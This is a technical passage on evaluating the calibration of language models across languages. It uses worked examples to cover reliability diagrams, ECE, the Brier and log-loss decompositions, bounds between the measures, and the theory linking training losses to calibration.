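| 0.75 | 71% | 70% to 80% | 71% to 79% |
| 0.45 | 41% | 39% to 51% | 41.4% to 48.6% |

The dots are the same in both languages, but the bars differ because their length depends on the number of answers in each bin. In A, only the dot at 0.95 falls outside its bar. In B, the dot at 0.45 is also outside, and the one at 0.75 is right at the edge. The measured error at 0.45 is 4 points in both languages, but B has 500 answers in that bin and A has 200. A reader who looked only at which dots fall outside might wrongly conclude that the model is miscalibrated at low confidence in B but calibrated there in A.

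A dot inside its bar means only that chance could plausibly explain its distance from the diagonal, which doesn't prove that the model is calibrated. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019) describes the bars as a hypothesis test of perfect calibration in each bin, so with many bins, some dots will fall outside their bars by chance. With ten bins and 90% bars, a calibrated model will have one dot outside on average. With 15 languages and ten bins each, about 15 of the 150 dots would be outside even if the model were calibrated in every language. One dot just outside its bar is therefore weak evidence of miscalibration, but a run of neighbouring dots on the same side of the diagonal is much harder to explain by chance.

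Isotonic curves can have a similar band around the diagonal. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) gives the steps: simulate outcomes for a calibrated model, fit a new curve to each simulation, and take the middle range of the curves at every confidence value. Dimitriadis and colleagues distinguish this consistency band from a confidence band, which surrounds the measured curve and shows where the true accuracy might be. The two look alike, so the caption should identify which one is shown. A consistency band is the right choice for testing whether the model is calibrated, and a confidence band is more useful for judging how large the error could be.

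Both kinds of band assume that the answers are independent. If a test asks several questions about one passage, a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong with high confidence. The real scatter is then larger than the bands show. It would be better to resample whole passages, with all their questions.

### One diagram per language

Recall the model that looked perfectly calibrated on its pooled English and Swahili answers but was miscalibrated in each language. Consistency bars make such a pooled result look even more convincing. Here is the same pattern in two languages, C and D, with 500 answers in each, all with a confidence of 0.7:

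| | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | 90% consistency bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 500 | 400 | 80% | 67% to 73% |
| D | 500 | 300 | 60% | 67% to 73% |
| Pooled | 1,000 | 700 | 70% | 68% to 72% |

The dots for C and D are far outside their bars, but the pooled dot is exactly on the diagonal. Its bar is also shorter because it covers twice as many answers, so the pooled diagram looks like stronger evidence of good calibration than either language's diagram could provide.

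The position of the pooled dot also depends on the mix of languages, so a test made up mostly of English questions mostly measures calibration in English. With 900 answers in C and 100 in D, the model would get 720 + 60 = 780 right, and the dot would move to 78%. The model would now look underconfident, even though it is overconfident in D.

Pooling can create a shape that no single language has. Suppose all of C's answers had a confidence of 0.5 and 60% were right, and all of D's had a confidence of 0.9 and 80% were right. Each language's own diagram would have one dot and therefore no slope, and would show that confidence should be higher for C and lower for D. The pooled diagram would join the two dots with a line of slope 0.5. A reader would conclude that the confidence values are too extreme, and might pull every value towards the middle.

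If a model is calibrated in every language, it is also calibrated on the pooled answers, apart from chance variation. A pooled diagram that is clearly off the diagonal therefore shows that the model is miscalibrated in at least one language, but it doesn't show which.

A correction fitted to pooled answers has the same weakness. Zhou and colleagues tried temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a number to make its probabilities more or less extreme, and fitted one number for all 15 languages. This improved the Brier score from 0.305 to 0.238 for Aya, which was overconfident across languages, but only from 0.230 to 0.226 for LLaMA3. They attribute LLaMA3's small improvement to the differences between languages. Its confidence gap was −19 points in Japanese, −2.5 in English and +2 in Yoruba, so a correction large enough for Japanese would have made the model overconfident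 in English and more overconfident in Yoruba.

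## Splitting a language gap into accuracy loss and calibration error

When a model's accuracy is lower in one language than in another, its mean confidence may be lower too, its confidence gap may be wider, or both. The definition of the confidence gap is enough to work out how much of the loss belongs to each. Since the gap is mean confidence minus accuracy,

accuracy = mean confidence − confidence gap.

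Subtracting this equation for one language from the same equation for the other gives

fall in accuracy = fall in mean confidence + rise in confidence gap.

In the running example, accuracy is 81 − 4 = 77% in language A and 64 − 4 = 60% in language B. Accuracy and mean confidence both fall by 17 points, so the gap between them stays at 4 points. Language E will be our name for the earlier version whose dots all lay 21 points below the diagonal, because the model kept its confidence from A but got only 60% right. There the gap rises from 4 points to 21, so the 17-point loss in accuracy all becomes additional overconfidence.

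Either term can be negative. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, LLaMA3's accuracy was 16.8 points lower in German than in English, but its mean confidence was about 25 points lower, so its confidence gap fell by about 8 points and it became more underconfident. Some of that drop may come from probability assigned to tokens that aren't answer options. In Yoruba, its accuracy was about 34 points lower than in English and its mean confidence about 29 points lower, so the gap rose by about 4.5 points.

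This split only concerns averages. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, use the term "global balance" for a model whose mean confidence equals its accuracy, and point out that this is strictly weaker than calibration. A third invented language, F, shows how much the averages can miss. The model gives the same confidence values as in B, but gets different numbers of answers right at each level:

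| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 200 | 150 | 75% | +20 points |
| 0.75 | 300 | 210 | 70% | +5 points |
| 0.45 | 500 | 240 | 48% | −3 points |
| All | 1,000 | 600 | 60% | +4 points |

Mean confidence in F is 64% and accuracy is 60%, as in B, so the identity gives the same split for both languages. But ECE is 0.2 × 20 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.5 × 3 = 7 points in F and 4 in B, and an answer with 0.95 confidence is much less trustworthy in F.

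### The Brier score in three parts

A decomposition that treats each confidence level separately can distinguish B from F. *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (Murphy, 1973) splits the Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, into reliability, resolution and uncertainty terms.

Murphy's derivation was long, but a shorter one uses only the fact that the mean of a squared quantity equals the square of its mean plus its variance. Suppose for now that all answers in a bin have the same confidence, conf_b, and let acc_b be their accuracy.

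1. For each answer, the error is confidence minus outcome, where the outcome is 1 or 0. Its mean over the bin is conf_b − acc_b. Its variance is the variance of the outcomes, acc_b(1 − acc_b), because confidence doesn't vary. The mean squared error in the bin is therefore (conf_b − acc_b)² + acc_b(1 − acc_b).
2. Averaging the first part over the bins, weighted by size, gives the reliability term.
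3. Averaging the second part gives the variance of the outcomes within bins. The variance of all the outcomes together is a(1 − a), where a is overall accuracy, and it equals the variance within bins plus the variance between them. So the second part comes to a(1 − a) minus the variance between bins.

For the 0.95 bin in A, the first step gives 0.04² + 0.91 × 0.09 = 0.0835. Averaging the 600 squared errors directly gives the same number.

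The result is

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty,

with

- reliability = Σ_b (n_b / n) × (conf_b − acc_b)²
- resolution = Σ_b (n_b / n) × (acc_b − a)²
- uncertainty = a(1 − a).

Reliability measures calibration error, so lower is better, despite the name. It uses the same differences as ECE but squares them. Resolution measures how much the accuracies in the bins differ from the overall accuracy. It is zero if the model is equally accurate at every level of confidence, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the share of answers that are correct.

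Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives the three terms a more practical meaning by changing the confidence values in two steps. The first step replaces each confidence value with the accuracy of its bin. This makes the model calibrated on this test and improves the Brier score by exactly the reliability term. The second step replaces every value with the overall accuracy, which worsens the score by the resolution term and leaves it equal to the uncertainty term.

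In language A, changing the confidences from 0.95, 0.75 and 0.45 to 0.91, 0.71 and 0.41 lowers the Brier score from 0.1403 to 0.1387, an improvement of 0.0016. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.77 then raises the score to 0.1771, so the model gains 0.0384 by varying its confidence between answers.

### The running example

Here are both decompositions for A and the three versions of a less accurate language:

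| | A | B | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 77% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Mean confidence | 81% | 64% | 81% | 64% |
| Confidence gap | +4 | +4 | +21 | +4 |
| ECE (points) | 4 | 4 | 21 | 7 |
| Reliability | 0.0016 | 0.0016 | 0.0441 | 0.0092 |
| Resolution | 0.0384 | 0.0409 | 0.0384 | 0.0147 |
| Uncertainty | 0.1771 | 0.2400 | 0.2400 | 0.2400 |
| Brier score | 0.1403 | 0.2007 | 0.2457 | 0.2345 |

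The Brier score is 0.060 worse in B than in A, but reliability is 0.0016 in both. Uncertainty is 0.063 higher in B, and slightly higher resolution offsets 0.0025 of that. Someone who read the Brier score as a measure of calibration would conclude that the model is much worse calibrated in B, even though every dot on its reliability diagram is in the same place.

Resolution increases from A to B even though AUROC falls from 0.77 to 0.72. The two measure related things, but the maximum value of resolution depends on accuracy. Resolution can't exceed uncertainty, and it equals uncertainty only when every bin is either all correct or all wrong. Resolution is 22% of its maximum in A and 17% in B. This ratio is easier to interpret than resolution itself when comparing languages.

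### Why a Brier gap isn't a calibration gap

E and F have similar Brier scores, 0.2457 and 0.2345, for different reasons. In E the model is overconfident by 21 points at every level, but its confidence separates easier questions from harder ones as well as it did in A. In F calibration is much better, but resolution is less than half that in E. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, warns that poor reliability in one forecast can outweigh poor resolution in another, so you can't tell from the score alone which fault a forecast has.

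Accuracy changes the Brier score even when confidence is identical. Yang and colleagues show that if a model gives every answer the same confidence q, the score is q² + a(1 − 2q), where a is the accuracy. At a confidence of 0.9, the score is 0.194 when accuracy is 77% and 0.330 when it is 60%. Slightly more than half of the increase, 0.073, is reliability, because the model is more overconfident at the lower accuracy. The other 0.063 is uncertainty. To correct for this, they reweight the answers to equal accuracy before comparing calibration.

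The difference matters for recalibration, which adjusts a model's confidence values after the fact. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado show that recalibration can reduce only the reliability term. Recalibrating separately in A and B would improve each Brier score by 0.0016 and leave the gap of 0.060 unchanged. In E, the same procedure would improve the score by 0.0441, which is about 42% of its gap with A before either language is recalibrated. Closing the rest would require a model that is more accurate in E or whose confidence values better separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

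They also split the loss that remains after recalibration into two parts. Adapting their example to language, suppose a model is tested in Swahili on equal numbers of science and history questions. It gets 90% of the science questions and 10% of the history questions right, and gives every answer a confidence of 0.5. It is perfectly calibrated and its Brier score is 0.25. Of this, 0.16 comes from giving both subjects the same confidence, and 0.09 would remain even if confidence were 0.9 for science and 0.1 for history. A reliability diagram would show only a single dot on the diagonal, so finding the 0.16 loss requires information about the questions themselves.

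Foster and Hart (2022) argue that calibration is a poor test of expertise because a forecaster can always make the calibration score arbitrarily small, and they recommend judging forecasters by the Brier score instead. That makes sense for deciding who forecasts best. But for checking whether a model's confidence has fallen along with its accuracy, the relevant part of the Brier score is the reliability term. Reporting all three terms of the score serves both purposes.

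### Uncertainty is highest at 50% accuracy

The uncertainty term is the variance of the outcomes. It is small when a model gets nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong, and someone who knows only the model's overall accuracy can then predict most outcomes. It is largest at 50% accuracy, where knowing the accuracy doesn't help predict whether an answer is right.

| Accuracy | Uncertainty |
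|---|---|
| 90% | 0.09 |
| 70% | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.21 |
| 10% | 0.09 |

The curve is symmetric, so a drop in accuracy from 70% to 30% leaves uncertainty unchanged, and a drop from 50% to 30% lowers it. A language in which the model does very badly can therefore look better than English. With the accuracies that Zhou and colleagues report for LLaMA3, uncertainty is 0.237 in English (61.2% correct), 0.218 in Swahili (32.2%) and 0.199 in Yoruba (27.4%). If reliability and resolution were the same in all three, the Brier score would be best in Yoruba, where accuracy is close to chance.

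In practice, resolution would probably also be lower in Yoruba, which would raise the score again. Still, whether lower accuracy increases or decreases the uncertainty term depends on whether accuracy in the two languages is above or below 50%. Comparisons between two languages above 50% can therefore be biased in the opposite direction from comparisons between two below it.

Resolution is never negative, so reliability must be at least the Brier score minus a(1 − a). Since a(1 − a) is at most 0.25, a Brier score well above 0.25 is enough to show that a model is miscalibrated. For example, Aya scored 0.305 before Zhou and colleagues applied temperature scaling.

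### Bounds between the measures

The confidence gap, ECE, reliability and the Brier score can't take just any combination of values. They always satisfy

|confidence gap| ≤ ECE ≤ √reliability ≤ √Brier.

Write d_b for conf_b − acc_b, the signed difference in a bin. The proof has three steps:

1. The confidence gap is the weighted average of the d_b, and ECE is the weighted average of their absolute values, so the gap can't be larger.
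2. Reliability is the weighted average of the d_b². The average of some squares is never smaller than the square of the average, because the difference between them is a variance. Applied to the absolute values of d_b, this means that reliability is at least ECE².
3. The Brier score is reliability plus the variance of the outcomes within bins, which can't be negative.

In A the four values are 4, 4, 4 and 37.5 points. The first three are equal because the difference has the same size and sign in every bin. In F the values are 4, 7, 9.6 and 48.4 points. The second is larger than the first because the differences don't all have the same sign, and the third is larger than the second because they vary in size.

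The reliability term also has an upper limit. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues prove that the mean squared calibration error is never larger than the mean absolute one, since squaring a number between 0 and 1 can't increase it. They weight bins by width, but the same proof works for weighting them by number of answers. An ECE of 10 points therefore means a reliability term between 0.01 and 0.10.

Reliability looks small next to uncertainty because it squares the gap between confidence and accuracy. If that gap is the same in every bin, an ECE of 4 points adds only 0.0016 to the Brier score, and an ECE of 21 points adds 0.0441. A reader who saw only the three terms might dismiss 0.0441 as minor, even though it corresponds to a model with 95% confidence and 74% accuracy. Taking the square root of reliability puts it back on the scale of confidence.

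The bounds can be used to check published tables without access to the data. The confidence gap alone ruled out Aya's average ECE, and the Brier score allows two more checks. If the Brier score is 0.16, ECE can be at most √0.16, or 40 points, so an ECE of 45 points is impossible. If mean confidence is 30 points above accuracy, the Brier score must be at least 0.3², or 0.09, so a score of 0.07 is impossible.

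The ECE that Zhou and colleagues report for Mistral in Bengali is also above √Brier.

The bound from the Brier score catches only large errors, because √Brier is usually around 40 points. A tighter limit is the average distance between confidence and outcome, which already ruled out the ECE reported for LLaMA3 in Chinese. A table that lists mean confidence separately for correct and wrong answers is enough to compute it:

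a × (1 − mean confidence when correct) + (1 − a) × mean confidence when wrong.

In A this comes to 25.6 points, against 37.5 for √Brier.

The checks also work on simple averages over languages. If the inequalities hold in each language, the average ECE is at least as large as the average gap and no larger than the square root of the average Brier score. Rounding may cause small violations. Larger ones may come from computing ECE with unweighted bins or bin midpoints, or from computing ECE and the Brier score on different samples or with different sources of confidence.

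Another possibility is a different definition of the Brier score. For multiple-choice questions, some programs average the squared error over all the options. Suppose a model gives 0.7 to a wrong option and 0.1 to each of the other three, one of which is right. The squared error on the chosen answer is 0.49, but the average over the four options is (0.49 + 0.81 + 0.01 + 0.01) / 4 = 0.33. An ECE for the chosen answers can then exceed the square root of that score even when both are calculated correctly. The formula a(1 − a) for uncertainty doesn't apply to this version either.

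### When confidence varies within a bin

The three terms add up to the Brier score only if all answers in a bin have the same confidence. With real confidence values, a bin usually contains a range. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, showed in 2008 that the full formula then has two more terms:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty + within-bin variance − within-bin covariance.

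The within-bin variance is the average squared difference between each confidence value and its bin's mean confidence. The covariance term is twice the average product of that difference and the difference between the outcome and the bin's accuracy. It is positive if answers with higher confidence are more often right within the bin.

For example, suppose one bin holds 100 answers with a confidence of 0.85, of which 80 are right, and 100 with a confidence of 0.95, of which 90 are right. Mean confidence is 0.90 and accuracy is 0.85. If this bin is the whole test, reliability is 0.05² = 0.0025, resolution is zero and uncertainty is 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275. These add up to 0.1300, but the actual Brier score is 0.1275. The within-bin variance adds 0.0025 and the covariance term subtracts 0.0050, which accounts for the difference.

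Stephenson and colleagues decomposed the Brier score of 4,928 forecasts of whether the equatorial Pacific sea surface would be warmer than normal. The score was 0.19, but with only a few bins the three-term sum was up to 25% higher.

To keep three terms, Stephenson and colleagues add the extra ones to resolution, because adjusting the confidence values can't easily remove them. Siegert's method, which replaces each confidence value with the accuracy of its bin, adds them to reliability instead. In the last example, replacing both 0.85 and 0.95 with 0.85 leaves the Brier score at 0.1275, so reliability would be zero even though the model is overconfident by 5 points at both levels. The replacement corrects the overconfidence but also removes a useful distinction between the two levels, and in this example these effects on the score cancel. It is therefore better to leave the extra terms out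 of reliability when measuring calibration in each language. The bounds still hold, provided that conf_b is the mean confidence in the bin, because the squared mean error in a bin can't exceed its mean squared error.

Using more bins makes the extra terms smaller but the accuracy in each bin noisier. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* shows that decomposing a finite sample overestimates how much recalibration could improve a model's score. The accuracies come from the same answers used to judge the recalibrated model, so part of the apparent improvement is luck. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) gives approximate formulas for the sampling variance of all three terms. These variances are worth reporting when one language has fewer questions than another.

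*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) avoids bins. It fits a recalibration method on part of the data, measures how much that method improves the score on the rest, and rotates the parts. The estimate is too low on average instead of too high, because no fitted method is quite as good as the best possible one. Its version also works for the absolute differences used in ECE, which the Brier score alone can't provide.

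### The same split for log loss

Researchers who train language models more often use log loss, which is −ln(confidence) for a correct answer and −ln(1 − confidence) for a wrong one. It has a matching decomposition. Bröcker credits the statisticians Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg with a similar result, from the early 1980s, for every proper score with two outcomes. (A score is proper if forecasters can't expect to do better by reporting a probability other than the one they believe.) Bröcker extended the three-term version to any finite number of outcomes.

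For log loss, entropy replaces the variance in the uncertainty term:

uncertainty = −a ln(a) − (1 − a) ln(1 − a).

This also peaks at 50% accuracy, where it is ln 2, or about 0.69. The squared difference in the reliability term becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

acc_b × ln(acc_b / conf_b) + (1 − acc_b) × ln((1 − acc_b) / (1 − conf_b)).

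Resolution uses the same expression with a in place of conf_b.

Log loss rises from 0.447 in A to 0.585 in B, again because uncertainty rises. But its reliability term, unlike the Brier score's, falls from 0.0097 to 0.0056. The model is overconfident by 4 points in every bin. The Brier score penalises that equally everywhere, whereas log loss penalises it more near 0 and 1. At a confidence of 0.95, 9% of answers are wrong, nearly twice the 5% that the confidence implies. At 0.45, 59% are wrong, compared with an implied 55%. Log loss penalises the first error about four times as much as the second, and B has fewer answers at 0.95. By this measure, the model is slightly better calibrated in B, even though it is less accurate there.

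Log loss is also fragile when a model outputs its confidence as a round number. A single wrong answer at 100% confidence makes the loss infinite, so programs usually cap confidence just below 100%, and the choice of cap can determine which language has the higher loss.

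## Why accuracy can fall while calibration error stays the same

In the running example, accuracy falls from 77% in language A to 60% in language B, while ECE is 4 points in both. At least four situations can produce this result, and they have different consequences for someone using the model. ECE alone can't distinguish them, but the confidence gap, AUROC, the reliability diagram and the size of the test usually can.

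### Confidence falls with accuracy

Mean confidence and accuracy are both 17 points lower in B than in A, so the confidence gap stays at +4 points. AUROC falls only slightly, from 0.77 to 0.72. A user who accepts only answers with a confidence of 0.95 will find 91% of them correct in either language, but will get 200 such answers in B and 600 in A.

A stable gap and a stable ECE don't quite establish this. Suppose the model gave the same confidence values as in B, but got 150 of the 200 answers at 0.95 right, 225 of the 300 at 0.75 and 225 of the 500 at 0.45. Accuracy is still 60%, and the gap and ECE are both still 4 points, but all the calibration error is now in the top bin, where only 75% of answers are right. AUROC drops to 0.66, and the reliability diagram has one dot 20 points below the diagonal and two dots on it. In B, by contrast, every dot stays where it was in A.

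### The error changes sign

In another invented language, G, the model is underconfident by 4 points at every level:

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 99 | 99% | −4 points |
| 0.75 | 200 | 158 | 79% | −4 points |
| 0.45 | 700 | 343 | 49% | −4 points |
| All | 1,000 | 600 | 60% | −4 points |

ECE is again 4 points because it uses the absolute value of each difference. The reliability term of the Brier score is 0.0016, as in A and B, because squaring also removes the sign. Only the confidence gap shows the change, from +4 points in A to −4 in G, because mean confidence fell by 25 points and accuracy by 17.

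Correcting the model's confidence requires knowing the sign of the error. Subtracting 4 points from every confidence value would eliminate the error in A but double it to 8 points in G.

LLaMA3's confidence gaps of −2.5 points in English and +2 in Yoruba are a real example of similar size and opposite sign.

### Confidence collapses to a single value

In language H, the model gives all 1,000 answers a confidence of 0.64 and gets 600 right. ECE and the confidence gap are both 4 points, as in B. If every answer had a confidence of 0.60 instead, ECE would be zero and the model would look better calibrated in H than in A.

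Because confidence is constant, AUROC is 0.5, and a user can't pick out a more reliable subset like the 200 answers in B that are 91% right.

A near-collapse is harder to interpret. Suppose the 600 right answers in H had a confidence of 0.641 and the 400 wrong ones 0.639. AUROC would rise from 0.5 to 1. ECE would stay at 4 points if both values fell in the same bin. If they fell in separate bins, it would rise to 47 points, because one bin would hold all the right answers and the other all the wrong ones.

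Chidambaram and colleagues prove that, with finitely many possible inputs, a tiny change in confidence can make the exact, unbinned ECE jump only if the model gives at least two inputs the same confidence. In their tests on image classifiers, binned ECE stayed close to a smoothed version that can't jump, so these jumps may rarely matter for ordinary models. They matter most when confidence has collapsed. A researcher who suspects a collapse should compute AUROC from unrounded values and check the histogram under the reliability diagram.

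### The test is too small

Suppose the test had only 100 questions and ECE was again 4 points in both A and B. With these confidence values, a perfectly calibrated model would average an ECE of about 5 points by chance. The result is therefore compatible with perfect calibration in both languages.

Two languages can also show the same measured confidence gap when the model is seriously miscalibrated in one of them. With 100 questions, the gap in language B has a margin of error of about 9 points, so a measured gap of +4 could come from a model that is really 5 points underconfident or 13 points overconfident. Equal gaps on a test this small are weak evidence that calibration is the same.

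Chance also raises ECE more in some languages than in others. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga et al., 2021) shows that it tends to add less to ECE when accuracy is very high than when it is near 50%. Another measure computed from the same 100 answers would have its own sampling error, so the main remedy is to use more questions.

### Telling the four causes apart

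The table compares A with a less accurate language in each case. ECE is 4 points throughout.

| Cause | Confidence gap | AUROC | Reliability diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence falls with accuracy (B) | Stays at +4 points | Similar: 0.77 in A, 0.72 in B | Dots stay in place and the histogram shifts left |
| The error changes sign (G) | Goes from +4 to −4 points | Can rise or fall; 0.67 in G | Dots move from below the diagonal to above it |
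| Confidence collapses (H) | Stays at +4 points | Falls to 0.5 | One dot near the diagonal holds all the answers |
| The test is too small | Margin of error includes zero in both languages | Margin of error is also wide | Most dots fall inside long consistency bars |

Real results can combine these causes. For example, confidence might partly collapse and also change from too high to too low.

### How training can produce calibration

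The first cause can arise from the way developers train language models. Training can lower a model's confidence in languages where it is less accurate, without the model having to judge how good it is at each language.

A base model has had only pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text. Developers measure its errors with log loss, usually called cross-entropy. Log loss is a proper score, so the true probabilities would minimise it, and true probabilities are calibrated. But no real model gets close to the true probabilities of all text, so this argument alone doesn't explain much about a real model's calibration.

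In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) show that a much weaker condition is enough for calibration. They work with yes-or-no outcomes and consider adjustments that depend only on the model's output, such as changing every confidence of 0.7 to 0.6. A model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no such adjustment would lower its expected loss.

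To see why, suppose a model gets 60% of answers right when its confidence is 0.7. Its average log loss on those answers is

−0.6 ln(0.7) − 0.4 ln(0.3) ≈ 0.696.

Changing the confidence to 0.6 lowers the loss to about 0.673, the lowest any single confidence could achieve. If no change in confidence would lower the loss, confidence already equals accuracy. The model can still be far from the lowest possible loss because it may fail to separate easy questions from hard ones.

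The result also has an approximate version. It uses smooth calibration error, a relative of ECE that doesn't need bins. To compute it, multiply each answer's outcome minus its confidence by a weight between −1 and 1, and take the average. The weight depends on confidence and can't change faster than confidence does. Smooth calibration error, or smCE, is the largest average that any such choice of weights can produce. For the squared loss,

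smCE² ≤ possible improvement ≤ 2 × smCE,

where the possible improvement is the most that a similarly smooth adjustment could lower the loss. In language A, subtracting 4 points everywhere improves the Brier score by 0.0016. The smooth calibration error is 0.04, and 0.04² is exactly 0.0016. So if training leaves almost no improvement of this kind available, calibration error must be small. Błasiok and colleagues prove similar bounds for log loss.

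This explanation depends on two conditions. The first is that the model must be flexible enough to make the adjustment. Błasiok and colleagues give a counterexample with logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to the data. "No" and "yes" cases are equally common, and the single input x is spread evenly from −3 to 1 for "no" cases and from −1 to 3 for "yes" cases. The true probability of "yes" is therefore 0 below −1, 50% between −1 and 1, and 100% above 1. No S-shaped curve of this kind can match these steps, and the one with the lowest log loss is badly miscalibrated. Always predicting 50% would be perfectly calibrated but would have a higher log loss.

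A deep network can usually represent such adjustments with a few extra layers. Błasiok and colleagues also analyse an idealised training procedure that minimises squared loss plus a penalty for complexity. If each such adjustment adds at most λ to the penalty, none can reduce the finished model's squared loss by more than λ, because including it would have lowered the total that training minimises. The model's smooth calibration error is then at most √λ.

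The second condition is that the model has low loss on new data. A network can fit a small training set almost perfectly and still be overconfident on anything else. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that this is why older image classifiers, such as those tested by Guo and colleagues, were poorly calibrated. Modern models train on so much data that their training loss and their loss on new data are nearly the same.

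*L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (2025) shows that a penalty on large weights can help calibration when data is limited. This fits Guo and colleagues' finding that more weight decay kept improving calibration after accuracy had peaked.

Błasiok and colleagues call the link between their theorems and real deep networks heuristic, because nobody has proved that ordinary training meets the condition the theorems require.

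### From tokens to answers

Next-token calibration is enough for a multiple-choice question with a one-letter answer. An open question is harder, because "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" give the same answer in different tokens. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extend the theory to such answers in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They sample 50 replies to each question, group them by meaning, and take the share in the largest group as the model's confidence in that answer.

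They prove that calibration over meanings is equivalent to a condition on the training loss. No adjustment such as "when the largest group has 70% of the probability, make every wording in that group less likely" may lower the loss. But a language model writes one token at a time, so it would have to start making this adjustment at the first token. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expect calibration only under three conditions:

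- The developers trained the model with cross-entropy.
- The questions resemble its training data.
- The model can easily learn to predict, from the question alone, how its own replies will divide among the possible answers.

The third condition doesn't require the model to predict which answer is correct. Researchers tested it by adding a small set of trainable weights to Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and training these weights to predict the split of answers directly from maths questions. Models that predicted the split well also tended to be well calibrated.

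They then ran more than 650 evaluations on two maths and two factual question sets, with models of up to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word, a phrase or a sentence. Across these models, accuracy and calibration error were not correlated. This is good evidence that a less accurate base model needn't be worse calibrated, but it comes from comparing different models, and all four question sets are in English.

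When the base models reasoned step by step on maths problems, they became underconfident. Suppose 30 of 50 replies to a question reach the right answer and the other 20 give various wrong answers. The most common answer is right, but its confidence is only 0.6. If this happens on most questions, accuracy is far above confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues expected poor calibration here because the model typically can't predict its final answer before reasoning. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect good calibration on multilingual maths tests when models reason before answering.

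Calibration can also worsen as a model generates longer text. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, 2025) compares a model's uncertainty about the text it generates with its log loss on human text. The two would match in a calibrated model, but the model's uncertainty per token grows as the generated text gets longer. Models with 70 billion parameters accumulate this error about as fast as models with 0.5 billion.

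For short answers, the theory explains how confidence could fall with accuracy in a less familiar language. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.95 in language A. In language B, the question contains a word that was rare in training, so several options seem plausible and the top one gets only 0.45. If the model gets 45% of such questions right, its log loss is 0.69 at a confidence of 0.45, but would be 1.67 at 0.95. Training therefore favours the lower confidence. A rare word in an English question would have the same effect, so the model doesn't need a separate estimate of its ability in language B.

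### When a language has little training data

Scarce data can lower accuracy without harming calibration. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that a calibrated base model must get some arbitrary facts wrong, particularly facts that tend to appear only once in its training data. In OpenAI's example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A language with less text probably has more facts that appear only once, although a model may also have learned those facts from English.

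These proofs use a weak form of calibration that applies to the probabilities of whole texts. OpenAI notes that a model with no knowledge of a language could satisfy it by assigning every possible text the same probability, much like the constant confidence in H.

Experiments on image classifiers also provide some evidence. Minderer and colleagues compared models pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. More data consistently improved accuracy. After temperature scaling, one model's ECE was 1.85, 1.82 and 1.85 points respectively, and a larger model's ECE showed no consistent trend. But all of these models were trained further on 1.3 million images of the same kind as the separate test images, so none was short of relevant training data, whereas a language model may have very little text in Yoruba.

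The theory can also cover several languages. Nakkiran and colleagues explain that a model will be calibrated on each part of its training data if no adjustment limited to that part would lower the loss. The model has to distinguish the parts, which should be easy when they are different languages. But an adjustment limited to a rare language has little effect on the total loss.

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) prove in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* that, except at a few network sizes, minimising squared loss calibrates a network on all sufficiently large groups that a smaller network can identify. For any one language, this guarantee limits the confidence gap multiplied by the language's share of the data. If the limit is 1 point, the gap can reach 10 points in a language with a 10% share. In a language with a 1% share, it can reach 100 points,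 which is the largest gap possible, so the limit has no effect.

A model could be very close to the lowest loss it can reach and still be badly miscalibrated in a language that makes up little of its training data. Suppose a model is overconfident by 20 points throughout a language that makes up 0.1% of the data. Correcting this would lower the average squared loss by 0.001 × 0.2² = 0.00004, about as much as correcting an error of just 0.6 points across all the data. The same paper states that its theorems don't cover the training algorithms used in practice or the amount of data those algorithms need.

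Scarce data can also break the two other conditions:

- **Low loss on new data.** If developers repeat a small collection of Swahili text many times during training, the model may memorise it. Its loss on that text will be low, but it may be overconfident on new Swahili questions.
- **Questions that resemble the training data.** A translated law exam may be unlike any Swahili text the model has seen. Nakkiran and colleagues make a similar point about TruthfulQA, an English test built around common misconceptions, where they wouldn't expect their theory to hold.

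### Training after pretraining

Most people use models that have been trained further to follow instructions. Some of this training uses cross-entropy, so the theory can still apply. Reinforcement learning instead rewards the model for good replies, and the reward usually isn't a proper scoring rule.

Suppose a question has two plausible answers, one with a 60% chance of being right and the other with 40%. The model gives the first answer with probability p and gets a reward of 1 if its answer is right. Its expected reward is

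0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p,

which is highest when p = 1. Cross-entropy would favour p = 0.6. The reward therefore pushes the model to give the first answer every time, with 100% confidence and 60% accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues did find that many instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, typically overconfident.

This kind of training could also remove the link between confidence and accuracy across languages. If it pushed confidence to nearly 100% in every language, any fall in accuracy would raise ECE by about the same amount, even if the base model had been well calibrated in every language.

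## The noise floor for a given sample size

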